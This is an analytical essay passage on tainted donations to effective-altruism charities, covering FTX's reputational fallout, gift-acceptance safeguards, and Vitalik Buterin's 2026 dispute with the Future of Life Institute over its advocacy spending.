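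*How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a forum post from mid-2023, estimates that members' satisfaction fell by 0.5 to 1 point on a 10-point scale. It also reports that over 30% of respondents had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders. Among the 951 people with ratings for both before and after the collapse, 43% were less satisfied, 53% gave the same rating and 4% were more satisfied. The average fall of about 0.6 points is larger than it sounds, because few people who rate a community 3 out of 10 stay in it and answer its surveys.

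*Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) found that members' average satisfaction had fallen further, from 6.99 shortly after the FTX collapse to 6.77 a year later. The movement had other controversies in 2023, so FTX can't explain all of this decline.

Few outsiders connected effective altruism with FTX. The forum post describes a survey of American students between November 2022 and February 2023, in which 233 had heard of effective altruism. Only 13 of them (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what the term meant or where they had first heard it. Among people who knew of effective altruism in surveys of the American public, only about 1% mentioned FTX, and attitudes toward the movement were no worse than before the collapse.

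These questions could easily miss some of the damage. A student who first heard of effective altruism from a friend in 2020 and later turned against it because of FTX might not have mentioned FTX in either answer. Among members of the public who knew about both effective altruism and FTX, attitudes were about 1.5 standard deviations lower. That would be a huge gap, but the estimate is very uncertain because so few people knew about both, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

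The post's evidence about donors is mostly anecdotal. A couple of large donors had become more cautious about funding the movement itself, a few others were giving more to compensate, and most had changed little. The post's guess is that fundraising for particular causes, as opposed to the movement, had hardly suffered. It also mentions reports that people who work in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX, but the surveys didn't test this. That may be the most important omission for AI safety, because its groups need the trust of officials and AI researchers more than that of the general public.

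FLI's accounts offer a rough check on whether its crypto money drove other donors away. Tax data in InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* show that FLI raised an average of $2.7 million a year from 2016 to 2019. In most years since Buterin's gift, donors other than FLI's own foundation have given a tiny fraction of that. They gave more in 2023, but only because one person gave $600,000. Donors may have disliked the crypto money, but a simpler explanation is that few people give to a charity that has just received half a billion dollars. Gifts had also fallen sharply in 2020, before the tokens arrived.

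Press and political attacks are easier to find than measured effects. In March 2024 Brendan Bordelon's Politico article drew attention to the size of FLI's gift, and the article's web address contains the words "crypto war chest". InfluenceWatch cites the article for the criticism that FLI's proposed limits on open-source AI models would protect the technology giants by making it harder for start-ups to compete. That criticism is about FLI's policies and would apply whatever the source of its money. The crypto origin made the story more colorful, but no survey or vote count shows that it reduced FLI's influence.

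AI safety groups without crypto money face similar criticism of their funding. Fortune (2023) covered an attack on Open Philanthropy for funding fellows who worked on AI rules in Congress, an arrangement many of Politico's sources called a conflict of interest. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) made a comparable complaint about a nonprofit whose funder had invested in Anthropic. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* describes insinuations, made without evidence, that one AI safety group was secretly funneling money through another. Opponents seem to object to any rich donor who wants to influence AI policy, and would probably have criticized FLI's money whatever its source.

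FTX gave critics a much stronger case. In an opinion piece for CoinDesk (2023), one writer asked how good a charity could be if fraud had paid for it. The writer found it depressing that grantees were talking about setting the money aside rather than returning it, a criticism to which groups still holding a fraudster's money have no good reply.

### Safeguards

Many charities have no rules for deciding whether to accept tainted money. Rahwan and Leuker surveyed 52 professional fundraisers. Half had dealt with tainted donors, but only 18 worked at institutions with a policy on them, and only four of those policies forbade gifts from criminals.

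A donor check works well for facts that are already public. Anyone who looked up Epstein could learn of his conviction, and MIT knew about it. Such a check would not have exposed the fraud at FTX in early 2022, when professional investors with far better access had missed it. But a charity could have noticed that Bankman-Fried controlled both an exchange and a large firm that traded on it. That was a reason not to depend heavily on his money, even though it didn't prove a crime.

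Checks should be stricter for larger gifts, since a charity can lose more by accepting them. In Rahwan and Leuker's experiments, professional fundraisers would have accepted 67% of $100 gifts from dubious donors but only 50% of $100,000 gifts. Whoever checks a gift should have no ties to the donor. Stanford's FTX gifts allegedly came at the direction of Bankman-Fried's father, a longtime professor there, according to Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*.

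According to the Directory of Social Change, Britain's Charity Commission expects trustees to accept or keep a donation unless they have good cause to refuse or return it. A board that turns down $5 million because crypto has a bad reputation should record what harm it expects the gift to cause.

Disclosure lets outsiders judge a gift for themselves. The Future of Life Institute names Buterin on its website, so critics can at least argue about the facts. Anonymity denies a bad donor public credit, but it can also hide a gift that the charity would be ashamed to defend, as at MIT. Anonymity also made little difference to what Rahwan and Leuker's participants would accept. For a donor with good reasons for privacy, such as MIRI's MKR investor, a charity could tell its whole board who the donor is and publish the amount and any conditions.

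Limits on naming cost a charity little and directly address the worry that donors use gifts to polish their reputations. Moody and Pratt observe that until recently most people who knew the Sackler name knew it from museums, not from the family's painkiller company. FLI named its fellowships for young AI researchers after Buterin, which has caused no scandal, but a charity can't know what a living donor will do next. A naming agreement should expire after some years and let the charity remove the name if the donor is convicted.

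Quartz describes a more ambitious arrangement proposed by the political scientist Rob Reich. A separate nonprofit would take money from "dastardly" people, choose the recipients itself, and set up some form of reparations for the donors' crimes. This would reduce donors' influence and might suit a future donor like Jeffrey Epstein, but it wouldn't protect recipients if the money was stolen. FTX's grants also passed through a separate nonprofit, and that hasn't stopped the suit against Goodly.

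A charity needs a plan for returning money before a scandal occurs. GrantStation's *Nonprofits and the Quest for Clean Money* reports that several British charities promised to return gifts from the Presidents Club after hostesses accused its members of sexual harassment. Some then found that their own rules didn't allow it and had to publicly withdraw the promise. An American charity should ask a lawyer in advance whether it can return gifts.

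A charity that quickly returns stolen money to the wrong party, such as the fraudster's foundation, may have to pay the estate as well. Open Philanthropy's Molly Kovite advised Future Fund grantees to avoid spending what they had, because the liquidators would probably ask for it. Under a good plan, a charity would move the unspent money to a separate account on the day the news breaks, and pay it out only to the estate or a court-approved fund, in return for a written release from further claims. The amount available to return depends on how fast the charity has been spending. After one year, a group that spreads a $1 million grant evenly over four years still has $750,000, while a group that has spent it all still has the obligation but no grant money left to meet it.

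## When the donor disagrees with how the money is used

Donors sometimes object to how a charity uses a gift it was entitled to accept. On March 13, 2026, Vitalik Buterin wrote on X that he was worried by some of the ways the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was using the proceeds of the Shiba Inu tokens he had donated. He almost certainly had no legal right to redirect the money, because he had attached no terms to the gift.

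### What a donor can demand afterwards

An unconditional gift belongs to the charity outright, and no later event entitles the donor to take it back. A restricted gift also belongs to the charity, but the charity may use it only for the purpose the donor chose or after the date the donor set. A donor can give $1 million unconditionally and still restrict it to cancer research.

Donor intent is what the donor meant the gift to achieve. It has legal force mainly when it appears in the terms of the gift.

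| Kind of gift | What the donor can demand later |
|---|---|
| Unconditional and unrestricted | Only that the charity use it lawfully for its charitable purposes |
| Restricted | That the charity keep to the purpose or date |
| Conditional | The money back, if the charity doesn't meet the condition |
| Any gift, with an unwritten intent | Usually nothing, though the donor may have a moral claim |

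Donors can find it hard to enforce even a restriction on how their gift is used. The state attorney general normally polices charities, and whether a donor can sue depends on the state and the gift agreement.

Buterin's best legal argument would rest on the roadmap FLI showed him in 2021. Under UPMIFA, the model law on charitable funds, a charity's written solicitation can form part of a gift's terms, so a college that raises money for a library can't simply spend it on a stadium. But Buterin describes the roadmap as a broad plan covering several risks, which would hardly rule out advertising. He complains that FLI changed its approach and doesn't claim that it broke a condition.

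Buterin's moral claim is more interesting because the gift was unexpectedly large. He gave about $500 million but expected FLI to get $10–25 million. Almost anyone knowingly giving $500 million would hire a lawyer to write terms, though few would for a $20,000 gift. Buterin also thought the price was about to crash, so a month of negotiation might have cost FLI most of the money.

Buterin's low estimate only partly explains why he set no terms. FLI spent $0.47 million in 2020, so even $10 million would have covered more than 20 years at that rate. He could have known that the donation would transform the organization, though probably not that FLI would be able to afford television advertising in five states.

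Buterin's gift brought in more than he expected, but FLI had no duty to treat the extra money as his, though it did have a good reason to listen when he objected. One could argue that he only agreed to give $25 million without terms. However, he gave tokens, not a sum in dollars, and their value could have moved either way. If they had brought in $1 million, nobody would have expected him to make up the shortfall.

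### Buterin's objection

According to Malwa, Buterin says that FLI shifted from the roadmap's approach to mainly cultural and political action. He had raised his concerns with FLI several times before going public.

Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires* quotes Buterin's warning that political campaigns with a lot of money behind them can "solve problems in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intends this.

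Buterin's main example is FLI's work on biological risk. He says FLI mainly tries to build safeguards into AI models and the machines that make genetic material, so that they refuse dangerous requests. He calls this fragile because people can jailbreak a model (trick it into ignoring its rules) or fine-tune it (train it further) until it complies. Supporters of safeguards may then want to ban open-source AI, because anyone who can download a model can remove its safeguards. He fears they may end up backing one "good-guy AI company" and trying to keep everyone else behind it.

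The first part of this argument is strong for downloadable models but weaker for synthesis machines, which have fewer makers and are harder to copy. A safeguard that stops most people also reduces risk even if a few experts get past it, and Buterin objects to relying on safeguards alone. The step to banning open-source AI is plausible, since FLI has already drawn criticism for proposing limits on open models. The last step applies poorly to FLI, which takes no money from AI companies and campaigns against their race to build more powerful systems.

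He also argues that governments tend to exempt their own security agencies when they restrict a dangerous technology. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy* reports that he cited leaks from government-run laboratories as an example of the danger. Exempting the military would seriously weaken a prohibition on superintelligence, one of FLI's central demands, because some of the most powerful developers could continue their work.

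Buterin also praised some of FLI's recent work, including its research on how to keep AI from concentrating power and its support for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which he liked because it united people across political parties, religions and countries. The declaration's 33 principles include mandatory labels for bots, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain serious harms, according to Hardin's *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026), an FLI press release. Its supporters range from the American Federation of Teachers to the Congress of Christian Leaders.

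Yet the declaration is itself cultural and political, so Buterin can't object to all such work. He seems to accept campaigns that bring together people who normally disagree, and to distrust those that use money to push through particular restrictions. FLI also funded at least one member of this coalition, the Institute for Family Studies, which was a 2025 grantee and received $550,000 (Future of Life Institute, *Institute for Family Studies*, 2026). The group may well have endorsed the declaration anyway, but the grant makes its support weaker evidence that the alliance was spontaneous.

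### FLI's case

FLI didn't immediately answer CoinDesk's questions about Buterin's concerns. Anthony Aguirre, its president and chief executive, had defended the campaigning in the weeks before the post. He argued in Hardin's *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (2026), dated February 9, that AI was already destroying jobs and influencing children, and needed safety standards like those for other powerful technologies. "This campaign isn't anti-tech, it's pro-human," he said. When the declaration came out on March 4, he accused AI companies of concentrating power in the hands of a few billionaires.

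Aguirre and Buterin both fear that AI companies could gain too much power. Aguirre thinks regulation can prevent this, while Buterin thinks the wrong regulation could give one company even more power.

According to Buterin, FLI justified its change of approach by pointing to the fast progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the lobbying budgets of the big AI companies. *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (Axios, 2025) reports that Leading the Future, an industry-backed political fund, aimed to spend tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 midterm elections. An offshoot, Build American AI, planned its own multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal instead of state rules. FLI's campaign had a budget of up to $8 million, so FLI has a good case that its opponents can outspend it, though that doesn't show that advertising was the best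 use of the money.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says on its finances page that Buterin has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions. His gift lets FLI turn down money from AI companies and governments, and because he attached no terms, FLI can also ignore his objections to how it uses the money.

Buterin accepts part of this. According to EtherWorld, he believes that donating to a charity doesn't mean endorsing all of its policies or having a role in making them. But people still partly blamed him for decisions he couldn't influence.

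### What FLI's spending shows

FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025. The shares below follow from the amounts on its finances page.

| Category | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to charitable organizations | $26.7 million | 58% |
| Contract and professional fees | $6.5 million | 14% |
| Media and outreach | $5.8 million | 13% |
| Personnel | $5.0 million | 11% |
| Events and travel | $1.7 million | 4% |
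| Office and other expenses | $0.5 million | 1% |

FLI's audited accounts don't list research or advocacy separately, because they sort spending by what FLI paid for rather than by its purpose. Media and outreach, the only category plainly about reaching the public, makes up 30% of the $19.5 million that FLI spent on things other than grants. A salary or a consultant's fee could have gone toward a technical report or a meeting with a senator. The accounts also don't state how much FLI spent on lobbying, which is narrower than advocacy because it means trying to influence particular legislation.

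The grants matter most, and FLI's published descriptions of them largely support Buterin. FLI's *2025 Grants* highlights eight, including journalism about AI and the technology industry, online videos, a faith-based initiative in Utah, a pro-family project and a fellowship for European policy careers. Two of the eight gave general support to groups that promote research and also try to influence policy. One of these groups, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, got $1.95 million, according to FLI's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026).

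A separate Future of Life Institute (FLI) program, *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, had a budget of up to $5 million and paid for movement building. Its 14 projects include work with German and Greek trade unions, parents, Buddhists and university students. One recipient is trying to make an international moratorium on scaling up AI seem normal. FLI also suggested large protests in its call for proposals, provided that applicants had evidence they would work.

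Still, these lists don't establish that most of the $26.7 million went to advocacy. FLI made many other grants in 2025 through separate calls for proposals. It still runs a PhD fellowship in AI existential safety under Buterin's name, according to Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*. FLI may also pay movement-building grants through "one of its donor advised funds", according to its call for proposals, and grants paid that way wouldn't be part of the $26.7 million.

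If FLI paid the full $5 million for movement building from its own accounts in 2025, those grants and the media spending would come to $10.8 million, or 23% of the total. The true share for advocacy could be higher, because other grants and much of the staff's time may also have gone to it. The figures are consistent with FLI mainly campaigning, but also with it spending half its money on research.

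There is clearer evidence of campaigning in 2026. FLI's "Protect What's Human" advertisements started in February in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026) puts spending in North Carolina alone at $1.2 million. The whole campaign could cost up to $8 million, 38% more than FLI spent on all media and outreach in 2025. FLI also held a one-day assembly in Washington for more than 650 leaders and advocates. Comparable figures for 2026 probably won't appear until mid-2027, since FLI's auditor signed the 2025 accounts in June 2026.

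The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has also narrowed its subject matter, though less than Buterin's complaint might suggest. Its home page still lists biotechnology and nuclear weapons as focus areas, but all four recent projects shown there are about AI. FLI now tends to address other risks through their connection with AI. In May 2026, for example, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) announced the end of an 18-month project with FLI on how AI affects global risks, including biological and cyber threats.

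Public campaigning wasn't new to FLI, either. It released a short film about killer drones in 2017, four years before Buterin gave it the tokens. FLI's *Communications* page credits its two films on autonomous weapons with more than 75 million views. "Pivot" is still a fair word for the amount of campaigning FLI now does and for its political range.

### Independence and accountability

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is funded by one past gift, so it doesn't have to win over donors each year, and unlike a company, it has no customers to satisfy. According to its accounts, it carried out no fundraising activities in 2025. If its advertising fails, nobody outside FLI and its related foundation can cut its budget.

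The five-member board is the main check on how FLI uses the money. FLI's accounts for 2025 list $470,826 in payroll costs and $333,185 in consulting fees paid to board members, so at least one director, and probably two, earned money from the organization they oversee. This is legal, and FLI has a conflict-of-interest policy, but directors with no financial ties would be better placed to question the strategy.

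FLI answers to some people, but none of them can make it drop a legal but ineffective program. An auditor checks its figures, and regulators can act if it breaks the law. It also has many hostile readers. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports fierce criticism from major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House. Lawmakers don't have to do what FLI wants.

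FLI can also point to polling, but it is weak evidence of public support for its policies. FLI reports that 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. That statement is so general that people could agree with it and still oppose criminal penalties for executives, or any particular law.

Donors are imperfect judges of a charity. They are often a few rich people who know less about the work than the staff do, and some have a financial interest in the outcome. FLI might avoid criticizing AI companies if it depended on them for funding, or soften its views on open-source AI to please Buterin if it depended on him. For a group that wants to restrict a powerful industry, independence is probably worth some loss of accountability. But that loss makes it more important for FLI to set public goals, publish what its campaigns achieved, and let someone with no stake in the result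 evaluate them.

### Buterin's later giving and views

Buterin has since put money into the kind of work he prefers. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* reports that he recently committed about $40 million for secure hardware and systems, which could improve privacy and cybersecurity. This is part of a strategy to build defensive technology so that society can withstand dangerous tools without controlling everyone who might use them.

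The $40 million is about 8% of what FLI got from his tokens. The argument for spending it on secure hardware is that such hardware keeps working whoever wins the next election and doesn't require a government to decide who may use AI. But better hardware takes years to develop and spread, so it could arrive too late if FLI is right about how fast AGI is coming. It also might not protect anyone from a system much more capable than its designers.

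Buterin returned to AI strategy that November in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, one of the writers who introduced him to effective altruism. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that people who think their AI company is endangering the world should quit and warn the public. Alexander opposes it and wants to preserve the option he calls plan C. Under that plan, as Buterin summarizes it, safety-minded companies would race ahead of the others, pause together just before AI becomes extremely dangerous, work on making it safe, and release it at the last possible moment.

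Buterin judges such plans by asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) describes his concern that if several laboratories followed plan C, each could regard the others as the danger, which would lead to an arms race. He warned FLI about a similar outcome in March, but FLI also opposes such a race, so by late 2026 the two sides were closer than their argument about the money suggests.

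They still seem to disagree about open models and political methods. Buterin sympathizes with the Chinese and other laboratories that let anyone download their models. His alternative to plan C combines public access to models with widely shared defenses, cryptographic checks and international oversight. That oversight would need governments, so he isn't against regulation in principle.

The essay also uses Alexander's distinction between symmetric and asymmetric weapons. A symmetric weapon, such as violence or emotional rhetoric, works equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong, while an asymmetric one, such as honest debate, favors people who are right. This distinction counts against television advertising as a tactic for FLI, because advertising is mostly symmetric and the AI industry can buy more of it. But Buterin also criticizes AI thinkers in the San Francisco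 Bay Area for preferring small coalitions to large ones, which counts in favor of FLI's declaration, since it is an attempt to build a large coalition.

### Terms a donor could set

A future donor who wants more say has several options.

| Term | Could it have stopped the 2026 advertisements? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Staged payments | Yes, if the donor withheld the next payment | The charity has to keep the donor happy |
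| Purpose clause | Yes, if it excluded advertising | A narrow purpose can go out of date |
| Sunset date | No, unless the money had run out | The charity may rush its spending |
| Giving directly to projects | Yes | The donor has to choose and oversee them |

FLI uses staged payments itself. In its movement-building program, it initially paid only the first year of a multi-year grant and made later payments depend on satisfactory progress. Most of those grants were for $100,000 to $500,000. Buterin's gift was about a thousand times larger and had weaker safeguards.

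To spread his gift of meme coins over ten years, Buterin would have needed someone to sell them first and hold the cash, because coins left in his wallet could have crashed. With ten yearly payments of $50 million from 2021, FLI would have received about half the money by the time he objected in public. He could then have stopped the payments, but FLI could no longer have claimed that its largest donor had no influence.

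A purpose clause gives the donor less power after the gift. Elon Musk's early support for FLI worked roughly this way. He funded a $10 million grant program for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial, and GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* describes a first round of about $6 million in 2015. Such a clause often has little effect at a large charity, which can spend the restricted money on research it would have funded anyway and move its own money to advertising. It would have constrained FLI, because FLI had almost no other money. But a clause requiring the money to go toward "reducing existential risk" would have been too vague to stop anything Buterin dislikes, and a strict ban on political work could have kept FLI out of the debate over the EU's AI Act.

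A sunset date requires the charity to spend the money, or pass it on, by a certain year. If FLI had been given ten years to spend $500 million, it would have had to average $50 million a year, close to what it spent in 2025. FLI would eventually have had to ask new donors for support, though this wouldn't have settled the argument about campaigning.

Giving directly to projects, as Buterin now does with secure hardware, avoids disagreements with an intermediary. But it also makes each project depend on one person's judgment and continued interest. A donor with strong technical knowledge may choose hardware projects well but judge nuclear policy poorly, which is one reason to fund an organization like FLI instead.

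When a gift's value is uncertain, the donor's best option may be to cap the unrestricted part. Buterin could have let FLI spend the first $25 million freely, which was the most he expected it to get, and required anything above that to go to research or to a second charity named in advance. Those terms would have covered the other $475 million. A US donor would need a lawyer's help, because a donor who keeps the power to take a gift back can lose the tax deduction. But a short agreement would have been enough, and FLI could still have sold the tokens immediately.
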